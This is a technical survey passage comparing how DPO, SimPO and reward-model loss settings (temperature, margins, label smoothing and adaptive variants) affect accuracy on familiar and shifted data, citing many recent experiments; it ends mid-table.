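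The size of the reward error depends on coverage, which is how well the training pairs represent the prompts the model will later receive and the responses it will produce. For example, if the pairs include many good and bad medical answers, they constrain the reward for medical answers fairly tightly, but if they include none, the model extrapolates that reward from other topics. The potential error in the final model therefore grows as β shrinks and as coverage worsens, and a small β is most dangerous where coverage is poor.

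But a small β amplifies correct rewards by the same factor. Where coverage is good, most of the amplified signal is useful, and a large β reduces its effect by keeping the model near a mediocre reference. A looser setting could therefore plausibly do better on familiar inputs, and a tighter one on unfamiliar inputs. This trade-off may not occur at the values people use, because real runs stop well short of the ideal solution and a network may extrapolate well.

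### Sweeps that favour caution

An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), showed that DPO and similar methods degrade at large KL distances from the reference model, much as reinforcement learning against a reward model does. The decline often began before the end of the first epoch.

*The Alignment Paradox* tests a narrower range of β but measures a specific harm, confident wrong answers to factual questions. The paper trains Mistral-7B-Instruct for one epoch on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs, then tests it on 22,267 questions from two trivia datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA. A wrong answer counts as a confident error if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.95. Calibration error is the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

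| Model | Confident errors | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1,615 | 0.357 | 47.8% |
| DPO, β = 0.20 | 1,595 | 0.370 | 47.4% |
| DPO, β = 0.10 | 1,630 | 0.377 | 47.2% |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 1,701 | 0.389 | 46.8% |

All three measures worsen steadily as β falls, but the changes are small. Reducing β from 0.20 to 0.05 adds 106 confident errors, or about 0.5% of the questions. A second run, apparently with the same settings as the β = 0.10 run, produced 1,641 confident errors rather than 1,630, so the difference of 35 between β = 0.20 and β = 0.10 may be partly noise. The increase from 1,630 to 1,701 between β = 0.10 and β = 0.05 is more convincing.

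Training longer did far more harm than loosening β. At β = 0.10, confident errors rose from 1,630 after one epoch to 2,409 after eight, and accuracy fell to 43.8%. This fits the idea that β matters because it affects how far training moves the model, since more epochs also allow the model to move further.

The same experiments include a variant of DPO that stops widening the reward gap, βΔ, once it reaches a ceiling. With this variant, the number of confident errors stayed between 1,591 and 1,599 at all three values of β, which suggests that the growing gap causes the extra errors. It is puzzling that the number varied so little, though, because a ceiling on βΔ should still let Δ grow four times as large at β = 0.05 as at β = 0.20.

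*GAW-PO* reports a much sharper decline in a wider sweep, which trained Olmo-3-7B on about 209,000 preference pairs with seven values of β from 0.2 down to 0.002. DPO's average score on the 11 benchmarks was highest near β = 0.02 and fell quickly at lower values. At β = 0.002, the model had lost almost all of its ability in every category.

The learning rate probably contributed to this collapse. The sweep used 10⁻⁵, five times the rate of the DPO run in the main comparison. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference model, and a high learning rate lets it cover more of that distance in one epoch. With a lower rate, the best β might have been smaller or the decline might have been more gradual.

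### Evidence for looser settings

The same sweep is also evidence against setting β too high. DPO did best near β = 0.02, a fifth of the common default of 0.1, on benchmarks whose tasks differ from ordinary preference data. If loosening β always improved the fit to the training pairs but hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks, the tightest setting should have scored best.

Changing how the loss treats rejected responses made even β = 0.002 usable. GAW-PO gives each rejected token a weight between 0 and 1, with lower weights for tokens that seem useful for writing the chosen response. One control gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, and another used random weights with about the same average.

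| Model | Average of 11 benchmarks | MATH | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.9 | 67.7 | 68.8 |
| GAW-PO weights, β = 0.1 | 42.0 | 70.4 | 73.5 |
| GAW-PO weights, β = 0.002 | 47.8 | 76.6 | 75.4 |
| Equal weights, β = 0.002 | 45.7 | 76.7 | 62.4 |
| Random weights, β = 0.002 | 44.5 | 76.6 | 53.9 |

All three weighted versions at β = 0.002 scored far above the starting model on average, so a small β alone can't explain the collapse of ordinary DPO.

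A simple calculation suggests that putting less weight on the rejected response helps by removing much of the incentive to make both responses less likely. Suppose training lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 50 and the rejected response's by 100. Under DPO, the gap between them grows by 50, so the loss falls even though both responses became less likely. If the rejected response's change is multiplied by 0.489, the gap instead changes by −50 + 48.9, or about −1, and the loss no longer falls.

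Scores fell on some individual tasks, which the averages don't show. With equal weights, the score on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, fell from 68.8 to 62.4, while the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, rose from 20.3 to 28.0. Whether β = 0.002 generalized well here depends on the coding benchmark.

In Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 sweep, the loss on held-out pairs similar to the training data was also lowest where the model had moved furthest from its reference, at β = 0.0025 and 0.003. The loss was higher when the model stayed closer, whether because β was too large or because it was so small that training stalled. The sweep didn't measure response quality at each β, however, and the UltraFeedback runs show that a model can move far and write worse responses without its validation loss rising.

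SimPO's settings suggest that no single temperature suits every model. Meng and colleagues chose a β of 2.0 or 2.5 for the models in their paper, but *GAW-PO* takes a β of 10 from their official code. In SimPO, a higher β reduces the lead that the preferred response needs over the rejected one. Without a target margin, a 90% preference requires a lead of 1.1 in log-probability per token at β = 2 and 0.22 at β = 10. The best value also depends on the quality of the preference data.

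Online DPO also reduces the risk of a loose setting by improving coverage during training. It repeatedly samples new pairs of responses from the current model and has a judge label them, so the labeled data keeps covering the kinds of responses the model produces as it changes. The judge can still mislabel the new responses, and then the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 models to write stories this way and found large differences between judges. In one comparison, a 4-billion-parameter writer learned from judges of the same size, and a larger fixed judge rated its stories on the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into ratings. The writer's rating peaked at 961 with a judge trained to give its verdict directly. With a judge trained to reason first, the rating peaked at 803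 and fell to 501 by step 460, even though reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs.

The default β in these experiments was 0.02, so how much a model over-optimizes can depend on the judge even when the temperature stays the same. The larger judge isn't a fully independent check, because the smaller ones were trained on its labels. The test prompts were requests for stories, like the training prompts, so the experiment shows how labels can fail on a model's new responses but provides little evidence about unfamiliar prompts.

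### Which of these experiments used shifted inputs?

| Experiment | Training pairs | Test | Familiar or shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruzhilov, 14 values of β | HelpSteer3 | Held-out HelpSteer3 pairs | Familiar |
| Kruzhilov, 2 values of β | UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs, AlpacaEval 2, IFEval | Both, with different metrics |
| *The Alignment Paradox*, 3 values of β | UltraFeedback | PopQA and TriviaQA | Shifted |
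| *GAW-PO*, 7 values of β | Dolci-Instruct-DPO | 11 capability benchmarks | Shifted |

The two UltraFeedback runs come closest to a direct test. Their losses on held-out pairs were equal, which implies that the β = 0.01 model had roughly twice the log-ratio gap, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was much lower. However, the runs also differed in learning rate, and the two evaluations used different metrics as well as different prompts, so the looser model might have written worse responses to UltraFeedback prompts too.

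The trivia and capability sweeps show that a loose β can hurt performance on shifted inputs, at least when combined with DPO's full penalty on rejected responses. Neither sweep also scored the models on new prompts from the training source, so the β that did best on shifted inputs might have been best there too. Ahrabian and colleagues' grid includes safety prompts from a different dataset, so it is more direct evidence on whether the ranking of settings changes.

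## Why does the best setting change with the dataset, and can the loss choose it?

The best value of β or γ depends partly on the preference pairs used for training. Some of the clearest figures come from β-DPO, a 2024 method that adjusts β during training. Fan and colleagues reproduce its win rates for low-gap pairs, in which the chosen and rejected responses have similar rewards, and high-gap pairs, in which the rewards are far apart.

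| Training pairs | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-gap | 43 | 37 | 33 |
| High-gap | 7 | 28 | 31 |

A developer who tuned β on the low-gap pairs would choose 0.1 and would lose 24 points by reusing that value on the high-gap pairs. Tuning on the high-gap pairs and reusing that β on the low-gap pairs would lose 10 points. This resembles the flip between familiar and shifted inputs, except that the training data changed here, so every cell is a different model. The table gives a reason not to copy a published β to a new dataset, but it doesn't show how two trained models would compare on new inputs.

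Fan and colleagues ran a similar test of γ by training Pythia-2.8B with SimPO and using GPT-4 as the judge:

| Training pairs | β | γ = 6 | γ = 3 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-gap | 2 | 3.2 | 46.9 | 49.5 |
| High-gap | 10 | 31.5 | 30.7 | 30.2 |

They conclude that γ matters much more on low-gap data. However, β also differed between the rows, and the target lead per token is γ/β. The low-gap runs had target leads of 3, 1.5 and 0.5, while the high-gap runs had 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The run that collapsed had a target lead of 3, which means the chosen response's typical token should be 20 times as probable as the rejected one's, compared with at most 1.8 times in the high-gap runs. High-gap pairs might also have collapsed with a target lead of 3.

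It is also hard to tell in advance whether a dataset is high-gap or low-gap. Fan and colleagues classify datasets by the reward model that labelled them, because a strong reward model can reliably rank responses of similar quality and a weak one can't. But when they measured gaps using the starting model's log-probabilities, on a scale from −1 to 1, the 95th percentiles were 0.23 and 0.33 for the two "high-gap" datasets and 0.35 and 0.28 for the two "low-gap" ones. A pair with a small gap under a reward model can evidently have a large one under the starting model.

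### How β filters pairs

With γ = 0, SimPO's push on a pair with lead m is β · σ(−βm). Raising β increases this push for some pairs and decreases it for others:

| Lead m | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (ranked wrongly) | 1.46 | 4.62 | 9.93 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.89 | 2.69 |
| 0.5 (well separated) | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.07 |

At β = 10, the wrongly ranked pair gets 148 times the push of the well-separated one. A large β therefore removes well-separated pairs from training almost entirely, which Fan and colleagues describe as filtering. Raising β further shrinks a pair's push once its lead exceeds about 1.28/β, which is 0.64 at β = 2 and 0.13 at β = 10.

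They use this to explain the β-DPO result. Low-gap pairs cluster around a lead of zero, and a small β makes them contribute about equally. High-gap data has more pairs at both extremes, so a large β helps by concentrating training on the badly misranked ones. This explanation fits SimPO better than DPO, but the β-DPO figures come from DPO. In DPO, all pairs start with equal weight, so β can't filter any out until training has made their leads differ.

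*Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) explains the same result through overfitting. Rho argues that easy pairs need a high β to keep the model from becoming overconfident, while hard pairs need a low β for the model to learn from a subtle preference at all.

### Wrong labels turn the filter against the developer

Concentrating on misranked pairs helps only if their labels are right. Suppose that 25% of labels are wrong, at random, and that the model ranks 80% of pairs correctly by the true preference. It will then disagree with the label on 35% of all pairs, made up of 20% where the label is wrong and 15% where the model is wrong. Labelling errors therefore account for 57% of the apparently misranked pairs, and this share rises to 75% if the model improves to 90%. A large β gives these pairs the most weight, so the problem grows as the model improves.

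An error rate of 25% is realistic. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that more than a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, are noisy. The paper itself analyzes how many wrong labels training can tolerate under a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. It assumes a limited number of training steps, as in practice.

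They represent each prompt by the model's final internal vector and assume that these vectors form two clusters on a sphere, with opposite answers preferred in each. If the clusters are far enough apart, the share of new pairs that the model misranks stays close to zero as long as the error rate ε satisfies

ε ≤ 1/2 − C · ((2 + k)/k) · √(log N / N)

Here N is the number of pairs, C is a constant, and k measures how tight the clusters are. (The paper writes k as γ, but it is unrelated to a target margin.) With tight clusters and plenty of data, training tolerates error rates close to one half. With looser clusters, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(k²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors. By that formula, an error rate of 25% requires four times as many pairs as perfect labels, and a rate of 40% requires 25 times as many.

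The theorem doesn't identify the best β for noisy data. In the theorem, β affects only how long the guarantee lasts, and doubling β cuts that time to a quarter.

Im and Li tested the theory by training Llama-3.1-8B on statements that express particular traits, with some labels flipped. Accuracy held up at higher label error rates for a trait whose two clusters were far apart than for "desire to remove safety precautions", whose clusters were closer. The distance also depended on the model. For the safety trait, it was 3.3 in Llama-3.2-3B, 5.1 in Llama-3.1-8B and 7.2 in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Models trained on identical pairs can therefore differ in how much label noise they tolerate. The test statements came from the same datasets as the training statements, so these results don't cover shifted inputs.

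### Adapting the temperature or the weight

If no single constant suits every pair, the loss could adjust it during training. β-DPO does this for each batch, using the batch's average log-ratio gap Δ:

batch β = β · (1 + a · (average Δ − Δ₀))

Here a is a scaling factor and Δ₀ is a threshold. Batches whose pairs the model already separates well get a higher β. The method also samples pairs with gaps near Δ₀ more often, which requires another constant to set the width of that range.

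Rho points out that the batch β can become negative. With a = 0.5, this happens when the average gap is more than 2 below the threshold. Training then pushes the model towards the rejected responses. A batch can also mix easy and hard pairs, which all get the same β.

Rho's alternative, MADPO, gives each pair its own weight. It first trains a separate reward model and uses that model's gap h between the chosen and rejected responses. The DPO loss for the pair is then multiplied by

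w = σ(c · h) / σ(h)

where c is above 1 for small gaps and below 1 for large ones. To see what this does, consider many similar pairs with h = 0.5, so that 62% of annotators prefer the first response. With c = 2, the weighted labels are equivalent to a 73% preference, and the best reward gap doubles from 0.5 to 1.

MADPO does less to restrain easy pairs. When the reward model's scores strongly contradict a label, MADPO sets the weight to 1, because the formula could otherwise make it enormous. For pairs with h = 3 and c = 0.5, the few reversed labels therefore keep their full weight, and the best gap falls only from 3 to 2.85, not to 1.5.

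MADPO needs four new constants: the upper and lower limits of c, the gap at which c crosses 1, and the sharpness of the transition. Rho says their best values typically depend on the dataset and recommends choosing them by cross-validation on held-out preference pairs. In summarizing Reddit posts, MADPO beat β-DPO by about 5% in net win rate at standard sampling temperatures.

### A margin for each pair

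Other methods keep β fixed and vary the margin. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, analyze the choice with four cases:

| Model's ranking | Reward gap | Push | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | At or above the margin | Small | Ideal |
| Correct | Below the margin | Large | Overfitting |
| Wrong | At or above the margin | Small | Underfitting |
| Wrong | Below the margin | Large | Ideal |

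"Overfitting" here means continuing to fit pairs that the model already ranks correctly, whether or not this hurts performance on new data. The underfitting case can't occur in SimPO with a positive γ, but it can in DPO, where the reference model can supply a negative margin.

AMaPO computes a margin from the pair's reward gap u and the batch's mean ū and standard deviation s. It calculates g = ū(ū − u)/s and sets the margin to β · e^g if g is positive and to zero otherwise. When the batch mean is positive, only pairs with gaps below it get a margin, which jumps from zero to β as the gap falls below the mean. With β = 2, ū = 1 and s = 1, a pair with a gap of 0.9 gets a margin of 2.2, while a pair with a gap of 1.1 gets zero, so the first pair has about three times the weight of the second. If the batch mean is negative, which is possible early in training, the formula instead gives margins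 to the better-ranked pairs.

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* introduces γ-PO, which does the opposite of what AMaPO is meant to do. It gives larger margins to pairs with wide gaps and smaller margins to ambiguous or misranked pairs, whose labels it treats as less trustworthy. At each step, it uses the margins that minimize the loss plus a penalty for unequal margins. A new constant, τ, sets the size of this penalty.

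*AlphaDPO* starts from SimPO's γ and adds α times a standardized measure of how much the model has widened the pair's gap relative to the reference model. Pairs whose gap has widened most therefore get larger margins. The method has α as a hyperparameter in addition to SimPO's β and γ, and it needs a reference model, which SimPO does not.

AMaPO and γ-PO treat misranked pairs in opposite ways because such a pair may be difficult or mislabelled, and its reward gap alone can't distinguish the two. Yet the reported gains are similar for both methods and for AlphaDPO. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, AMaPO beat SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.4 points, γ-PO by 1.9 and AlphaDPO by 2.1. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The papers didn't all use the same reward model to label their pairs, so each rule might suit its own data. But the gains could also come from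 having more hyperparameters to tune on the same benchmark.

An ablation of AMaPO suggests that the best rule for setting margins also depends on the starting model and its data. AMaPO gives well-ranked pairs a margin of zero. Giving them a nonzero margin lowered the win rate for Llama-3-8B-Base from 26.4% to 22.3% but raised it for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 46.1% to 48.6%.

The evidence that γ-PO handles noisy labels is also weak. Its developers flipped 20% of the training labels for Mistral-7B-Instruct and averaged three win rates from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. SimPO's average fell from 26.9 to 23.1 with its original margin, and from 29.0 to 24.7 with γ-PO's margins. The γ-PO version still scored highest of the four methods compared, but it also lost the most points.

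### Replacing the constants

Fan and colleagues' own method, ξ-DPO, removes β by turning the lead into a ratio. Write A⁺ and A⁻ for the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses:

ratio = (A⁺ − A⁻) / |A⁺ + A⁻|

The ratio lies between −1 and 1, and multiplying both log-probabilities by β would leave it unchanged. Training minimizes the squared distance between the ratio and a target, ξ, but pairs already past the target get almost no gradient. Without this exception, the loss would pull well-separated pairs back together. Removing it lowered the win rate of one Llama model from 57.5% to 21.7%.

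Before training, the developer computes the ratio for every pair and sets the target ξ at a chosen percentile of those ratios, the 95th for low-gap datasets and the 99.9th for high-gap ones. If the resulting target is 0.35, the rejected response's average log-probability must be about twice as far below zero as the chosen one's, and if it is 0.90, 19 times as far.

Small changes to the percentile made little difference, but choosing the wrong category could lower the win rate sharply. Using the 99.9th percentile on a low-gap Llama dataset cut the win rate from 57.5% to 19.2% and produced repetitive text. Using the 95th on a high-gap Mistral dataset cut it from 33.2% to 29.3%. Since the measured gaps don't separate the two categories, a developer with a new dataset would have to trust the classification by reward model or try both percentiles. ξ-DPO makes the search much smaller, but the developer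 still has to choose the setting.

SimPER, a 2025 method, has neither β nor γ. Its reward is based on perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable a text is under a model. When Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with SimPER, the win rate was 24.3%, compared with 30.2% for SimPO and 33.2% for ξ-DPO. But they used ξ-DPO's learning rate, and SimPER might have done better with its own.

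| Method | What it adapts | New constants | Tests described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | β for each batch | Scaling factor, threshold, filter width | Low-gap and high-gap training pairs |
| MADPO | Weight of each pair | Four, plus a reward model | Reddit summaries |
| AMaPO | Margin of each pair | None (β remains, γ goes) | Chat benchmarks, shifted pairs, academic benchmarks |
| γ-PO | Margin of each pair | τ | Chat benchmarks, flipped training labels |
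| AlphaDPO | Margin of each pair | α, plus a reference model | Chat benchmarks |
| ξ-DPO | One margin for the dataset | Percentile (β and γ go) | Chat benchmarks, database queries |
| SimPER | Nothing | None | Chat benchmark |

In the database test, ξ-DPO was trained and tested on separate parts of one dataset, Spider. It answered 69.0% of queries correctly, compared with 68.7% for SimPO.

### Does adapting to the training data help on new data?

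Adaptive methods address a real mismatch between a constant and the training pairs, but they get no information about inputs that the training pairs don't represent. Whether they help on those inputs is an empirical question, and AMaPO's ranking test is the most relevant evidence among these experiments. Deng and colleagues measured each model's reward accuracy, first on familiar prompts and responses and then on pairs where both the prompts and the models that wrote the responses were new:

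| Starting model | Familiar: DPO | Familiar: SimPO | Familiar: AMaPO | New: DPO | New: SimPO | New: AMaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 69.7 | 78.0 | 79.3 | 67.4 | 75.9 | 83.0 |
| Llama-3-Base | 64.7 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 60.3 | 76.3 | 76.9 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 82.2 | 81.4 | 82.9 | 72.9 | 85.6 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 79.2 | 84.5 | 84.0 | 66.2 | 93.2 | 94.3 |

The new pairs are easier because they contrast the best and worst of several responses, so only comparisons between methods on the same test are meaningful. For both Mistral models, AMaPO's lead over SimPO was larger on new pairs than on familiar ones. For the Llama models, SimPO led on familiar pairs and AMaPO led on new ones, each by about a point or less. Adapting to the training data therefore didn't make performance on new data worse, at least for ranking.

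The same table shows that results on familiar data can be misleading. On Mistral-Instruct, DPO scored 0.8 points higher than SimPO on familiar pairs but 12.8 points lower on new ones. This compares two losses rather than two settings of one loss, so it isn't direct evidence about β or γ.

Better ranking also didn't guarantee better responses. The batch size used to compute AMaPO's margins is in effect another constant, and Deng and colleagues varied it. Raising it from 16 to 64 increased accuracy on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, a ranking benchmark, from 24.5% to 25.8%, but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 27.9% to 22.1%. AMaPO also scored below SimPO on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, for all four starting models, although every score was under 9%.

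An adaptive loss can still have a constant whose best value depends on the benchmark. As α increased in AlphaDPO, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 kept rising, while the style-controlled win rate on Arena-Hard rose and then fell. The training data was the same, so the best α can't depend on the data alone. The two metrics correct for different biases, which may explain some of the difference.

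Cross-validating MADPO's four constants on held-out preference pairs, as Rho recommends, could make the original problem worse, because it would fit all four to the training source.

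## Do margins and softened labels help reward models judge unfamiliar responses?

Loss hyperparameters are easier to test in separate reward models than in DPO or SimPO. A reward model ranks responses but doesn't write them, so researchers can use the same metric, ranking accuracy, on both familiar and unfamiliar pairs. Several papers compare reward models trained with and without a margin or softened labels.

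### Training a reward model

Developers usually start from a chat model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single score, r(x, y). They then train it on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(u), where u is the reward gap. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its second family of open models, subtracts a margin m from the gap:

reward-model loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m )

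The margin m varies by pair, unlike SimPO's γ. Meta's annotators rated each chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better than the other, and a stronger rating gave a larger m. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), one response is rated 5 and the other 2, so m is 3. If both responses start with the same score, this margin raises the initial size of the loss gradient with respect to the score difference from 0.50 to 0.95.

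Developers use a reward model to train a language model, called the policy, to earn high scores. During this training, the policy's responses soon drift away from those in the reward model's training pairs. Meta warns that the reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly on these unfamiliar responses, so the company collected comparisons from the latest policy before each new round of training.

Even choosing among samples shifts the distribution of responses. If a developer generates n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, the KL divergence from the original policy is about log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.0 for n = 405. The response kept is also the one whose score is most likely to be too high.

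### Margins on familiar pairs

Meta reports that the margin made its helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs with clearly different responses. These pairs were already the easiest to rank. The finished model ranked 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs correctly, but only 54.7% of "negligibly better" ones. The test pairs came from the same annotation batches as the training pairs.

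Meta later dropped the margin because its benefit shrank as the dataset grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The benefit may have shrunk because annotators disagree more often about similar responses, so a large dataset already conveys preference strength.

In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 rate the strength of preferences in part of HH-RLHF and used the ratings as margins. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs GPT-4 had annotated and from 60.8% to 61.7% on HH-RLHF's test set, but both sets come from the same source as the training data.

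Their own method needs no ratings. Much like AMaPO, it uses the average reward gap in each batch as a margin for pairs whose gap is below that average. If the average is 1, a pair with a gap of 0.5 gets a push of 0.62 instead of 0.38. Accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of five models and six datasets, with a median gain of 0.7 points. Gains this consistent are hard to attribute to chance, but the gain on HH-RLHF shrank from 6.3 points for the smallest model to 0.3 for the largest. The test pairs again came from the same datasets as the training pairs.

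Ranking accuracy can also fail to show the effects of different margins. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) compares a constant margin with margins based on GPT-4's scores for each pair. The two models reranked answers about equally well, but their score distributions differed. The paper suggests that the GPT-4 margins may help prevent overfitting to the style and length of machine-written answers.

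### How softened labels limit confidence

Reward models and DPO use the same smoothed loss, −(1 − ε) log σ(u) − ε log σ(−u), where u is the reward gap. Because log σ(−u) = log σ(u) − u, the loss equals −log σ(u) + εu. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) derive this form in *GRAM*, and its second term penalizes large gaps. Training pushes the gap wider with strength σ(−u) − ε. With ε = 0.1, this push is 0.40 at a gap of 0, zero at 2.2 and −0.08 at 4, so training shrinks an overconfident gap. With a margin of 1 and no smoothing, the push at a gap of 4 is still 0.05.

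Label smoothing shrinks the score gap that minimizes the loss, but it doesn't change which response should score higher. With ε = 0.1, that gap falls from 2.2 to 1.5 if 90% of annotators prefer a response, and from 0.41 to 0.32 if 60% do. Any gain in accuracy must therefore be indirect. For example, smoothing might make the model rely less on features that separate the training pairs perfectly but fail elsewhere.

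A loss can combine the two constants, m and ε. If it subtracts the margin from u in both terms, the best gap for a pair with one label is m + log[(1 − ε)/ε], which is 5.2 when m = 3 and ε = 0.1. Each pair then has a finite target gap that grows with the strength of the preference.

### Same responses, different labels

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, tested margins and smoothing on HH-RLHF. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders and measured each pair's preference strength as the average of the models' reward gaps. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, which suggests that many of those labels were wrong. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the highest preference strength, but on only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

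They then used this strength as each pair's margin. The printed formula puts the margin outside σ, where it would have no effect on training, but this is presumably a misprint. A pair with a strength of −2 starts with a push of 0.12 instead of 0.50, so the margin should reduce the influence of wrong labels. They trained one model with only the margin. For others, they flipped suspect labels, with or without a margin, or smoothed them and added a margin.

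The validation pairs had three sets of labels: the original ones, GPT-4's, and those on which the two agreed. The baseline and the margin-only model did best on the original labels, peaking at around 4,500 steps and then declining. On the other two sets, their accuracy fluctuated widely, while the models with flipped or smoothed labels stayed stable. A developer who looked only at the original labels would have missed this benefit and rejected smoothing. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ε, because it smoothed only the labels of suspect pairs and always combined smoothing with a margin.

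Wang, Zheng and colleagues also trained policies against these reward models without a KL penalty. The policy's KL divergence rose rapidly and erratically late in training with the baseline and margin-only reward models, but rose steadily with the others. In GPT-4's evaluations, however, all four modified reward models, including the margin-only one, produced policies that handled harmful prompts better than the baseline's policy did.

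Label smoothing helped most clearly on the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences. When a reward model was trained on these pairs alone, its training loss fell quickly while its validation loss rose. Adding a margin alone helped slightly, smoothing helped more, and combining the two was particularly effective.

### A direct comparison on familiar and unfamiliar pairs

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested margins and label smoothing on familiar and unfamiliar data in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They trained reward models on 400,000 or 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. The margin came from the dataset's quality scores, and smoothing used ε = 0.1. They tested Gemma-2B on 8,000 held-out pairs and two unfamiliar sets: HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and human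 judgements from the chat benchmark MT-Bench.

| Training pairs | Loss | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Margin | 72.0 | 75.0 | 72.6 |
| 400,000 | Smoothing | 71.5 | 72.1 | 71.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Margin | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 |
| 40,000 | Smoothing | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 |

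With 400,000 pairs, the margin barely changed the score on familiar data but raised the scores on both unfamiliar benchmarks, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. With 40,000 pairs, it raised the familiar-data and MT-Bench scores but slightly lowered the HHH-Alignment score. Label smoothing lowered the familiar-data and HHH-Alignment scores at both sizes and raised the MT-Bench score only with 40,000 pairs.

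HHH-Alignment has only 221 pairs, so the margin's 1.6-point gain there is three or four pairs. Variation between training runs may matter too. With 400,000 training pairs, averaging the scores of three ordinary models trained with different random seeds raised accuracy to 76.8% on HHH-Alignment and 73.7% on MT-Bench. Averaging helps only if the models make different mistakes, and here it helped more than the margin did.

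They also tested Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models:

| Model, training pairs | Loss | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 400,000 | Ordinary | 68.2 | 95.5 | 38.0 | 73.8 | 65.3 |
| Gemma, 400,000 | Margin | 70.2 | 95.8 | 38.4 | 73.9 | 72.5 |
| Gemma, 400,000 | Smoothing | 70.6 | 94.4 | 37.3 | 73.2 | 77.4 |
| Gemma, 40,000 | Ordinary | 64.5 | 95.8 | 37.3 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
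| Gemma, 40,000 | Margin | 66.1 | 97.2 | 37.5 | 56.8 | 72.7 |
| Gemma, 40,000 | Smoothing | 61.1 | 91.6 | 39.0 | 53.8 | 60.2 |
| Mistral, 400,000 | Ordinary | 76.3 | 96.6 | 52.4 | 86.7 | 69.5 |
| Mistral, 400,000 | Margin | 74.5 | 96.4 | 51.5 | 85.3 | 64.8 |
| Mistral, 400,000 | Smoothing | 76.3 | 97.2 | 49.8 | 85.8 | 72.3 |
| Mistral, 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.2 | 89.7 | 50.7 | 74.7 | 57.9 |
| Mistral, 40,000 | Margin | 62.8 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 70.7 | 43.6 |
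| Mistral, 40,000 | Smoothing | 72.1 | 94.1 | 47.1 | 67.5 | 79.7 |

At both training set sizes, the margin raised Gemma's average and lowered Mistral's. Most of the large changes come from reasoning, where Mistral's scores with 40,000 pairs range from 43.6% to 79.7%. Safety accuracy is more consistent. Label smoothing lowered it in all four comparisons, by 0.6 to 7.2 points, even where it raised the average.

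The appendix prints the smoothed loss with σ(u) in both terms, which makes it the ordinary loss multiplied by 0.8. This seems more likely to be a misprint than an error in the code. But if the code matched the printed formula, the smoothing rows are close to repeat runs of the ordinary loss, and their differences mostly reflect chance.

Yang, Ding and colleagues also used the reward models to select the best of up to 405 responses, which they graded with a stronger reward model. The margin made the reward model more robust in this test, but only the responses were out of distribution, because the prompts came from Unified-Feedback. Their own method, which trains the model to keep generating text while it learns to score responses, helped more than either the margin or softened labels. With 400,000 training pairs, it raised Gemma's accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 73.4% to 79.8% and its accuracy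 on familiar data by 1.1 points.

### Smoothing in a generative reward model

*GRAM* introduces a reward model that is given two responses and predicts the token "A" or "B" for the better one. The reward gap u is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two tokens. GRAM trains on unlabelled responses before learning from labels. Wang, Gan and colleagues compared it with a generative baseline that skips this first stage, using 400,000 Unified-Feedback pairs for each. The table gives accuracy with and without smoothing at ε = 0.1. "Label-token" smoothing shares probability between "A" and "B" only, while the standard version presumably spreads it over the whole vocabulary.

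| Model | Smoothing | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
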